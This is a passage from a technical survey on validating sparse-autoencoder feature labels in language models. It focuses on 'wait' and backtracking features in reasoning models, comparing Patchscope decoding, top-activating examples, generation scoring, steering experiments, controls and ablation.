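| The readings agree | The feature detects and promotes the same thing, or the way researchers chose the feature made this result likely | Rewrite the passages without the word | "Fires on 'wait' and promotes 'wait'" |
| Examples clear, Patchscope blank | The injection scale is wrong, or the feature suppresses tokens, acts through attention or needs other features | Decode a vector with a known meaning, then change the feature in passages where it fires | "Fires on final answers; effect unknown" |
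| Patchscope clear, examples mixed | The feature fires wherever a word is likely to come next, the corpus lacks its usual trigger, or the output comes from the prompt | Read the tokens after each peak, decode unrelated vectors and write new test passages | "Promotes 'wait'; trigger unclear" |
| The readings contradict each other | The feature responds to one thing and promotes another, or one reading is wrong | Test each reading separately, then look for a link | "Fires on full stops and promotes 'wait'", if both pass |

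None of these outcomes is enough by itself to justify the label "a backtracking feature".

When the examples are clear and the Patchscope is blank, the prompt may be unable to show what the feature does. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change what its position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it, without favouring any recognisable token. A Patchscope prompt that ends at the inserted vector has no later positions, so the second effect can't influence the first output token. Liu and Deng also found that features are most involved in attention in the middle layers, so this mismatch could easily occur at layer 15 of a 32-layer model.

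It helps to change the feature where it naturally fires. Liu and colleagues' agent intervenes at the feature's most active token in a real passage and lists the tokens whose logits rise or fall, so it can also reveal tokens the feature suppresses. Feature 32252 in the "wait" study, for example, fires on final answers. To test whether it suppresses "wait", one would compare the probability of "wait" after the answer with and without the feature.

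When the Patchscope is clear and the examples are mixed, the pattern may lie in the tokens that follow each peak, or the corpus may lack the right trigger. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that appeared never to fire, according to Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and used output-based descriptions and tokens to generate about 1,600 prompts for each. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the features from MLP layers. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was only the beginning-of-text marker and one other token. Such prompts are unlike natural text, so the experiment shows that these features can fire but not what they usually respond to.

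Liu and colleagues search for triggers more systematically, by inserting every token in the vocabulary into a short template, for example one that puts the token after the word "The". For one feature, this search and its follow-ups process about 0.59 million token positions, compared with 4.72 million for a pass over their corpus. The resulting input descriptions scored nearly as well as those that started from corpus examples (88.5% against 91.4%). A feature for abandoning an approach would probably need more context than a short template provides, although the agent can change the template.

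Two readings that seem to contradict each other are sometimes halves of a common phrase. Arad and colleagues describe a layer-18 feature in Gemma-2-2B that is tied to the word "contact" but makes the model write "lenses". A layer-13 feature tied to forms of "enter" makes it write "into". If a feature fires on "wait" and its Patchscope gives "let", the two readings may also be parts of one phrase, since "let me check" often follows "wait".

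Looser links require more caution, because a language model can connect almost any two descriptions. For example, Liu and colleagues count as linked a feature that fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Two researchers independently rated 40 features without seeing the automated scores, and agreed with the automated judge's pass-or-fail decisions in 95% and 92.5% of cases. But people can also be too generous, so a useful control would be to pair each feature's input description with another feature's output description and count how many mismatched pairs pass.

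### When agreement is weak evidence

For the top features in the "wait" study, agreement between the readings is less informative than it looks. Troitskii and colleagues had already chosen these features by latent attribution, which multiplies a feature's activation by $\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}M$, where $M$ is the total probability of the wait tokens and $\mathbf{a}$ is the residual stream in the reasoning text. Now suppose a Patchscope adds $s\,\mathbf{v}_j$ to the stream $\mathbf{a}'$ at the end of its prompt. For a small injection scale $s$, the probability of the wait tokens changes by about

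$$\Delta M \approx s\,\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{a}'}M$$

Both measurements trace the same vector's effect on the same tokens through the same later layers, and only the surrounding text differs. If the two gradients pointed in the same direction, every feature with a positive score would also raise "wait" in the Patchscope. In practice the gradients will differ somewhat, but the Patchscope still does little to show whether the feature represents the word "wait" or the act of backtracking.

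Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that a feature tracks backtracking, $W$ the hypothesis that it only detects the word, and $E$ a test result:

$$\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(W\mid E)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid W)}$$

The calculation below is an original illustration with made-up probabilities, not a published result. It starts from even odds each time.

| Result | Probability if backtracking | Probability if word detector | Ratio | Updated probability of backtracking |
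|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector decodes to "Wait" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The top examples in reasoning text contain "wait" | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| The feature still fires after a paraphrase removes "wait" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.875 |
| The feature stops firing after that paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The first result doesn't change the odds, because both kinds of feature would probably decode to "Wait". The second barely changes them, because "wait" and backtracking usually occur together in this text. The paraphrase test is informative because the two hypotheses predict different results. The likelihood ratios from several results can be multiplied only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. Getting "Wait" from both a Patchscope and the logit lens should not count as two separate pieces of evidence, since both methods start from the same vector.

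Decoding to "Wait" would be more informative if the feature had been chosen without regard to its effect on that word. If only one in a thousand random features decoded to "Wait", doing so would be good evidence that a feature has something to do with the word, but it still wouldn't show whether the feature represents the word itself or the behaviour that goes with it.

Some evidence suggests that agreement is useful when the readings are less closely tied. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied SAE features in the image-processing part of two vision-language models. They wrote one description of each feature from the images that activate it most. To get the second, they gave the model a blank white image, added the feature vector at every position and asked the model what was in the image. The more similar the two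 descriptions were, the better the first scored on nearly every measure. Agreement may partly reflect how easy a feature is to describe, but it would still be a useful filter.

Two wrong readings can also agree by accident. According to the supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, the largest Gemma 3 model described a blank image as a bird in flight even when the researchers added no feature. If a feature's top images all happened to contain birds, someone could mistake that default answer for confirmation that the feature represents birds.

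### One hundred disagreements checked by hand

Kharlapenko and colleagues used Llama 70B to check whether descriptions from their explanation prompt agreed with Neuronpedia's automated labels. It marked about 49% of the features as disagreements. The researchers then judged a random sample of 100 of these by hand, under a strict standard and a forgiving one. Under the forgiving standard, a description could convey the broader meaning of a word such as "compile" without naming it.

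| Verdict | Forgiving | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's description is correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the automated label is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both are correct, but the correct description is not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are incorrect | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is difficult to interpret | 8 | 5 |

The "top three" are the descriptions from the three injection scales, out of 32, that the automatic score ranked highest. When all 32 are counted, the model's descriptions were correct for 68 features under the forgiving standard, compared with 44 for the labels. Under the strict standard, this advantage disappeared, with 59 for the descriptions and 60 for the labels. With only the top three, the descriptions were correct for 49 features under the strict standard.

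The changes between the columns also suggest that the judgments are noisy. The stricter standard was meant for the model's descriptions, yet the number of correct labels rose from 44 to 60. That rise of 16 is two thirds of the descriptions' 24-point lead under the forgiving standard.

The sample contains only pairs that Llama 70B had marked as disagreements, so these figures are not accuracy rates. The pairs it marked as agreeing could all be wrong or all be right, so the forgiving counts imply that the descriptions were correct for anywhere from about 33% to 84% of all the features compared. For the labels, the range is 22% to 73%. Kharlapenko and colleagues had already removed features with low self-similarity, which their method tends to describe badly.

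The competing labels were also weak, because Neuronpedia had produced them with GPT-3.5, which was given only a few top-activating examples for each feature. A stronger model with more examples, including some from weaker activations, might have done better. The results show that the explanation prompt can correct some poor labels, but not that it is more accurate than a careful reading of the examples.

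The hand check covered 100 cases where the automated comparison had reported a disagreement. Both explanations were correct in 35 of them under the forgiving standard and 39 under the strict one. More than a third of the reported disagreements were therefore false alarms, so it makes sense to reread both explanations before running further tests.

### Generation scoring as a referee

If two explanations really conflict about what activates a feature, generation scoring can often settle the disagreement by testing whether texts written from each explanation activate it. Pepper and colleagues describe an event-handling feature, latent 41101 in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that had seven competing explanations.

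| Source | Explanation, shortened | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated label | Completing a code snippet | 2% |
| Untrained insertion, scale 1 | A small hill or mound | 0% |
| Untrained insertion, scale 2 | A device that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| Untrained insertion, scale 3 | A formal meeting or announcement | 3% |
| Trained adapter, scale 1 | Event listeners and callback functions in code | 100% |
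| Trained adapter, scale 2 | Code that defines a new event handler | 98% |
| Trained adapter, scale 3 | Code that defines an event-handling function | 100% |

The automated label is accurate, since an event handler is a piece of code, but it is so generic that 51 features share it. Few of the code snippets written from the label involved events. The description of a device that reports events is wrong about the device but close to the idea of an event handler, which may be why it scored higher than the other untrained descriptions.

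Pepper and colleagues call this case "cherry-picked but not unique". They looked for features where every version of the automated label had a hit rate of 0 out of 10 and at least one of the model's descriptions had 10 out of 10. They found 30 among 4,541 features in this SAE (0.7%) and 87 among 3,243 in another (2.7%). Corrections this large are rare, and these counts don't include cases where the label was better.

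A high hit rate alone doesn't show that a feature responds specifically to what the description names, so Liu and colleagues also test near misses, which are prompts that fall just outside the description. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of matching prompts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that don't. A description with 100% on the first and 20% on the second would score 33%. For latent 41101, suitable near misses would be functions that have nothing to do with events.

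Generation scoring can only settle disagreements about what activates a feature. Suppose a feature fires on full stops after a doubtful result and promotes "wait". The label "full stops after a doubtful result" should score well, while the Patchscope's label, "the word 'wait'", could score badly even though it correctly names the effect. That low score wouldn't mean the Patchscope had failed.

Claims about a feature's effect on the output need a separate test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the feature while the model continues prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. A language model reads the description and picks the matching set of texts from the three, so guessing would be right a third of the time. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also scores its explanations on both the input and output sides.

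### Combining the two kinds of description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used their two tests to check whether a combined description is better than either kind alone. One method used top-activating examples, another used the logit lens, and a third amplified the feature on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens' logits changed most. The results below are for SAE features from the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with margins of error of 2 to 3 percentage points.

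| Basis of the description | Passed input test | Passed output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Logit lens | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Logit changes | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| Raw data from all three, given to one language model | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| The three finished descriptions, joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Giving all the raw data to one language model improved the input score by about 6 points over the examples alone, while the output score stayed within the margin of error. Joining the finished descriptions gave the highest output score but scored 17 points lower than the examples alone on the input test. One reason may be that a writer given a joined description can't tell which part describes the trigger, and so bases some test sentences on the wrong part. Separate fields for the trigger and the effect would avoid this.

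Neither of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output-based methods is the token identity Patchscope used in the "wait" study. They leave methods that insert vectors into other prompts to future work. They also warn that their methods may work poorly on features that are hard to express in words, such as ones that track position in a text.

Ferrando and colleagues combined the two sources differently. They showed the model the five images that activate a feature most and added the feature vector while the model processed them. To score each description the model produced, they generated images from it and estimated the probability that such an image activates the feature more strongly than a random photograph. For Gemma 3, this probability was 0.675 with only the vector and a blank image, 0.723 with only the top-activating images, and 0.788 with both the vector and those images. In a separate control,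 random vectors scored about 0.44, so the blank-image descriptions depended on the feature.

The vector also corrected some mistakes that came from the images. For one feature, the top images gave a bird on a branch among blossoms, the vector alone gave intertwining branches with berries, and the two combined gave a flowering tree branch. Ferrando and colleagues also compared the region each description refers to with the region where the feature fires, and examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most on this measure. When a heatmap marked the active region of each image, more than 40% of these features were described as an animal from the images but as background from the vector. Adding the vector to the images reduced that share only to about 39%.

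Hiding the inactive parts of the images worked much better, reducing the share to 7.7%, or 4% with the vector added. In text, one could similarly highlight the active tokens and check whether a label describes them or only the subject of the passage.

The two readings require very different amounts of computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing all the MLP features in Gemma-2-2B from examples takes about $3.9\times10^{16}$ operations, even with only 3.2 million tokens of text. The logit lens takes about 1/140 as many operations, and logit changes take about 1/390 as many. Most of the computation for the examples comes from running the model over the corpus, which researchers have to do only once for all features.

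A rough calculation gives an even larger gap for the "wait" study. Using the estimate of two operations per parameter per token from the vision study's supplement, running 20 million tokens through two 8-billion-parameter models takes about $6\times10^{17}$ operations. Decoding 100 vectors with a 50-token prompt takes about $8\times10^{13}$, or 8,000 times fewer. But once the corpus run is done, finding examples for another feature takes very little computation. The Patchscope therefore saves the most computation when nobody has recorded the activations and only a few features need interpreting.

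Testing and revising both descriptions takes more compute. Liu and colleagues' agent uses about 760,000 language-model tokens per feature, or 76 million for a shortlist of 100. On 100 Gemma features, its output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for descriptions written once from logit changes. This comparison favours the agent, because it revises its descriptions using feedback from the same kind of score. On a small Qwen model, its output descriptions scored only 41.7%, or 49.0% when it could reuse strategies it had learned on Gemma, so its performance on a reasoning model is hard to predict.

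A language model given the examples and the decoded tokens together may write a coherent description that hides a conflict between them. It is safer to write and test the two readings separately first, then keep both alongside any combined description.

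## Checking a label by steering the model

Top-activating examples come from finished text, and the usual Patchscope prompt gives the model nothing to reason about. A label can fit the results of both methods and still be wrong about what the feature does while the model works on a problem. Researchers often test labels by steering, which means adding the feature vector to the residual stream as the model writes. If a feature's label is "goes back to the initial approach", steering with it should make the model start over.

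### The formula and its settings

Troitskii and colleagues change the reasoning model's stream $\mathbf{a}_i$ at position $i$ as follows:

$$\mathbf{a}'_i = \mathbf{a}_i + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_k\rVert}\,\mathbf{v}_k \qquad \text{for } i \ge t$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_k$ is the feature's vector in the reasoning model and $t$ is the position of the last input token, so steering affects that token and every new one. Dividing by the length of $\mathbf{v}_k$ removes its arbitrary scale, and multiplying by the length of the stream makes the added vector $\alpha$ times as long as the stream for every feature.

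The study used large steering strengths, between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction. If the feature vector is perpendicular to the stream, steering at strength $\alpha$ gives a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ between the steered and original streams. This is 0.89 at a strength of 0.5, 0.71 at 1 and 0.55 at 1.5.

Galichin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues instead scale by the feature's highest recorded activation:

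$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} + \gamma f_k^{\max}\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

Scaling with $\gamma$ keeps the intervention closer to the feature's natural range than scaling with $\alpha$. Suppose a feature never contributes more than a tenth of the stream's length. Setting $\gamma = 2$ adds a vector twice as long as the feature's largest natural contribution, or a fifth of the stream's length, while setting $\alpha = 1.5$ adds one fifteen times as long as that contribution.

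Troitskii and colleagues steer at layer 15, the crosscoder's layer. When steering starts and how long it lasts also matter. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) steered three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models toward greater confidence. Steering from the first token lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 0.4 to 2.3 points. When they started after 5,000 tokens, the largest loss was 0.7 points. They suggest that early overconfidence prevents backtracking at steps where it would help.

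### Four features on one problem

Troitskii and colleagues used a single prompt for their qualitative runs, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. They began steering at the token before the first "wait", as in latent attribution, and generated up to 200 tokens. They ran each of the 100 features at ten strengths (±0.5, ±0.75, ±1, ±1.25 and ±1.5). The paper shows eight of the resulting 1,000 continuations.

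| Feature | Group | Strength | What the model wrote | Behaviour, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31748 | Top 50 | 1.25 and 1.5 | Recalls "Goldlerian Numbers" and news about the U.S. government | Random knowledge recall |
| 744 | Bottom 50 | 1.25 and 1.5 | Keeps proposing to return to the original problem and start over | Go to initial approach |
| 188 | Bottom 50 | 1.25 and 1.5 | Repeats "I don't know" | Uncertainty |
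| 25929 | Bottom 50 | 1.0 | Briefly tries another approach, accepts the answer and stops thinking | Conclusion |
| 25929 | Bottom 50 | −1.25 | Asks whether there is a solution without 2 | Re-trying |

Feature 744 is the most convincing case. Its steered text is repetitive but stays on the problem, and it matches the top-activating examples of the bottom group, some of which show the model restarting. Feature 188 may promote only the phrase "I don't know", since its continuations contain little else. The text for feature 31748 drifts away from the problem entirely, which may mean that steering damaged the model's output, not that the feature is for recalling knowledge.

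The "re-trying" example for feature 25929 is weak evidence because the unsteered model also looks for a solution without 2 at this point. Attributing the behaviour to steering would require showing that it happens more often in steered runs than in unsteered ones. The "conclusion" example is more informative, though it is only one continuation.

### Results on MATH500

Troitskii and colleagues also steered with these four features on MATH500, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The unsteered model answered 86% of the problems correctly. They sampled 100 problems where its response contained "wait", 81 of which it had answered correctly. They steered at a strength of 1.5 for only the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole response made the text worse. GPT-5-nano then rated how well each response matched the intended behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 100.

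| Feature | Accuracy (baseline 81%) | Median added length | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | 84% | 429 tokens (28%) | 83 |
| 744 | 81% | 473 tokens (39%) | 58 |
| 25929 | 79% | 310 tokens (21%) | 31 |
| 31748 | 61% | 526 tokens (45%) | 36 |

With 100 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 81% is about 4 points, so the first three features had no detectable effect on accuracy. The drop to 61% for feature 31748 is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop is also consistent with the incoherent text this feature produced on the primes problem.

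Feature 25929 is supposed to make the model conclude, but steering with it increased the median response length by 21%. The steering strength of 1.5 was higher than in the "conclusion" example, and steering stopped after 100 tokens. All four features lengthened the response, so the extra tokens may come from the model recovering from a disturbance. Steering with random vectors of the same magnitude would have tested this, but the study reports no such run.

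Troitskii and colleagues believe the judge underrates adherence, based on their own reading of the responses. But the judge's prompt names the intended behaviour, which could also inflate ratings when that behaviour is barely present. Scoring unsteered responses, or scoring steered responses against another feature's label, would provide a baseline. Even a high rating describes only the text. Steering feature 188 produced a rating of 83 for uncertainty, but the model still solved 84 of the 100 problems.

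### Why a stronger "wait" feature can delay "wait"

The study's broadest steering test used all 100 features on the primes problem and counted the characters before the first "wait". Strengthening the bottom features delayed the word considerably, as their selection would suggest. Unexpectedly, strengthening the top features also delayed it slightly. Troitskii and colleagues attribute this to oversteering, or adding so much of a vector that the model no longer works normally. For many of the top features, strengthening the feature quickly made the model write "WaitWaitWait".

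A toy model shows how adding too much of a feature can weaken its effect. Suppose a later layer rescales the residual stream to length 1, then promotes "wait" according to the product of the feature's strength and the strength of a signal for the start of a sentence. If the feature has strength $\alpha$ and the signal has strength 1 before rescaling, the product after rescaling is $\alpha/(1+\alpha^2)$. It rises from 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.50 at $\alpha = 1$, then falls to 0.46 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 0.30 at $\alpha = 3$, because a stronger feature makes the rescaling shrink the signal more.

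The starting point may also explain part of the delay. The unsteered response has "Wait" immediately after the token where steering begins, so its distance is zero and no feature could shorten it. Any top feature that produced something else first would raise the average. For example, if 30 of the 50 features gave "Wait" at once and the other 20 gave it after 200 characters, the average would be 80. A better test of the top features would start where the model normally continues without "wait". The paper also doesn't explain how continuations with no "wait" were counted, which matters because negative steering of some top features made the word disappear.

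The steered output "WaitWaitWait" helps clarify the Patchscope result for the top "wait" features. The repetition prompt couldn't show whether these vectors stand for the current word or the next one. Reasoning text has no pattern to copy, so a vector for the current word should produce a word that follows it, as the "primary" feature described by Arad and colleagues produced "school". The top "wait" features behave more like Arad and colleagues' "hair" feature, which produced "hair" over and over at high strength. This suggests that the vectors stand for the next word.

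Steering supports the Patchscope reading that these vectors promote the word, but it is not a fully independent check, because at a strength of 1.5 the feature vector dominates the stream at every steered position, much as it does when a Patchscope replaces the stream. Neither result is evidence of backtracking. Troitskii and colleagues' best guess is that these features contribute literally to the wait tokens, and they say it is unclear whether the features can trigger any particular reasoning pattern.

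### Steering and benchmark scores

Even if amplifying a feature makes a model solve more problems, the feature may not represent reasoning. Galichin and colleagues found gains for several features in the same DeepSeek model, while Ma and colleagues found flat or falling scores in Gemma-3-12B. Both groups steered with $\gamma = 2$. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, before and after steering.

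| Study | Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues | 61104 | 53.3% → 66.7% | 50.0% → 53.0% |
| Galichin and colleagues | 16778 | 53.3% → 56.7% | 50.0% → 51.0% |
| Galichin and colleagues | 3942 | 53.3% → 56.7% | 50.0% → 46.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | 1053 | 26.7% → 20.0% | 37.9% → 13.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | 0 | 26.7% → 10.0% | 37.9% → 20.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | 578 | 26.7% → 26.7% | 37.9% → 33.3% |

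The way the features were selected explains part of the contrast. Galichin and colleagues first steered with all 46 of their reasoning features on MATH500. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. They kept the nine that improved accuracy, plus feature 3942 because it shortened responses, and their main table lists seven of these ten. Ma and colleagues instead took the three features with the highest Cohen's d. An unscreened sample of Galichin and colleagues' features would also have shown mostly unchanged or slightly lower scores.

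The gains are also small in absolute terms. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise of 13.4 points for feature 61104 is four more correct answers. All the features are compared with the same unsteered baseline, so if that baseline scored low by chance, every feature would look helpful. Feature 61104, which produced the largest gain, slightly shortened the model's reasoning on all three benchmarks, while feature 16778 lengthened it by 14 to 21% and helped less.

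The drops in Gemma's scores are also weak evidence that its features are unrelated to reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and scores of 13.6% and 20.2% suggest that steering damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer at all. Ma and colleagues regard steering performance as an unreliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

### A direction that works in only one of two models

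Steering can reveal an effect that a list of decoded tokens misses. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same DeepSeek model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B. They steered with a difference of means rather than a sparse feature. To compute it, they ran the base model on text written by the reasoning model, averaged the base model's layer-10 activations at tokens roughly 8 to 13 positions before a backtracking sentence, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.

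Adding this vector to the reasoning model reliably made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. A vector computed the same way from the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the first, and it also caused backtracking only in the reasoning model. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation. This is a good reason to steer both models when they share a crosscoder feature, because a label based on the reasoning model's behaviour may be wrong for the base model.

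The logit lens did not connect the base-derived vector with words like "wait", so its effect must depend on later layers. Ward and colleagues tested whether the vector represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive, and its meaning is still unclear. Its direction was also present in much of the model's text and did not cleanly track backtracking, so a vector that causes a behaviour can be a poor detector of it.

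Their main measure was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which they checked against judgments by GPT-4o and people. For comparison, they also steered with other vectors, including the average activation, random noise and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these, but random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often while the text stayed coherent. An increase in "wait" is therefore evidence for a label only if it exceeds what noise produces.

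### When the word does the work

A language model's earlier output affects what it writes next. If steering makes a reasoning model write "Wait", the model has already learned to follow that word with a doubt or a check. The vector may therefore have changed only one token, and the model's normal behaviour may have produced the rest.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector to improve the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B when added after the last layer. The vector mainly made the model begin its response with "To". When they put "To" at the end of each prompt instead of adding the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

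The best comparison for "wait" itself comes from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They took wrong MATH500 answers from the model in the "wait" study, added "wait" to the end of the reasoning and let the model continue, which corrected 21% of the answers. When they also steered the continuation with an SAE feature, 33% were corrected. The inserted word can't explain the extra 12 percentage points, but part of the gain may come from a separately trained router that chose which of five reasoning strategies to promote for each problem.

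Fang and colleagues also directly raised the scores of words associated with each strategy. Judges compared the results on AIME problems with the unsteered text, and saw clearer backtracking in 30% of cases with this method and 69% with SAE steering. In one example, raising the score of "another" led the model to write "let me check m=another value" and carry on as before, while steering made it look for a different approach. Fang and colleagues conclude that the features encode more than keywords.

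That conclusion needs qualifying because their SAE was trained on the model's last layer. No later layer processes a vector added there, so the vector can act only by changing the probabilities of the next token. A feature can shift the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at once, not just a few keywords, but it can change the model's strategy only through the words the model writes.

Written text can affect a model's later behaviour more than an internal change does. At points where a model had proposed an answer and was about to backtrack, Cheng and colleagues either steered the last token toward confidence or added a sentence expressing confidence. Steering reduced the immediate probability of a word like "Wait" far more, but the added sentence made the model more likely to finish reasoning within 128 tokens, in all three models. A claim about backtracking therefore requires measuring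 later behaviour as well as next-token probability.

Researchers can separate the vector's effect from the word's effect by controlling both. In the made-up example below, they either stop the model from writing "wait" or insert the word themselves, in each case with and without steering. The figures are the share of continuations that abandon the current approach.

| Run | If only the word matters | If the vector does more |
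|---|---|---|
| No steering, "wait" blocked | 10% | 10% |
| No steering, "wait" inserted | 40% | 40% |
| Steering, "wait" blocked | 10% | 35% |
| Steering, "wait" inserted | 40% | 60% |

The third run is the most useful. If the model still abandons its approach more often when it can't write "wait", the feature has an effect beyond that word. Researchers would also have to block "Hmm" and "Alternatively", or the model could use them as substitutes.

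### Controls

Steering with random vectors of the same length shows how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the model. Vectors of unrelated features are a second comparison, because they can push the text off topic when random vectors may not. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B with features unrelated to the question. In 7.4% of responses, the model interrupted itself with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. It never did so in 7,892 unsteered trials. Llama-3.1-8B rarely did it when steered, but neither model had the reasoning training that makes "wait" so common.

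The off-topic text seems to cause many of these corrections. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model a response that began off topic, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. Someone who saw only the steered responses could mistake an unrelated feature for a self-correction feature. Feature 31748 could be mislabeled in the same way, since its continuations go off topic and contain "Wait".

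The right strength differs between features. McKenzie and colleagues saw restarts in at most 2.7% of responses when they used the same strength for every feature, because it was too strong for some and too weak for others. Calibrating each feature separately gave the 7.4%. Fang and colleagues start with a high strength for each feature and lower it until the model stops repeating itself. Results at several smaller strengths are also worth reporting. A steady rise in the probability of "wait" from a strength near zero is better evidence for the label than an effect that appears only when the text is already breaking down. The smallest strength in the "wait" study, 0.5, is too high to show whether there is such a rise.

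A steering test needs several prompts because a feature can seem to cause whatever the model was about to do anyway. Cheng and colleagues tested their directions at 500 points from five benchmarks, half where the model had settled on its final answer and half where it went on reasoning. A similar set for "wait" would include places where the model normally backtracks and places where it doesn't.

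Even with all these controls, steering shows only what a vector can do. Cheng and colleagues note that the model may not naturally use a direction as strongly as steering applies it. Ablation, which sets the feature to zero, avoids this problem because it stays within the feature's natural range. If feature 744 helps the model return to its initial approach, removing it should make such returns rarer than removing other features that are about as active. McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar test on 26 features associated with self-correction. Removing them cut the rate of restarts by 25%, while removing random features did not reduce it.

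If removing one feature changes nothing, other features may be producing the same effect. Removing related features together, as Hu and colleagues did with their formatting and hesitation features, can reveal this. But the result supports a label for the group, not for each feature in it.
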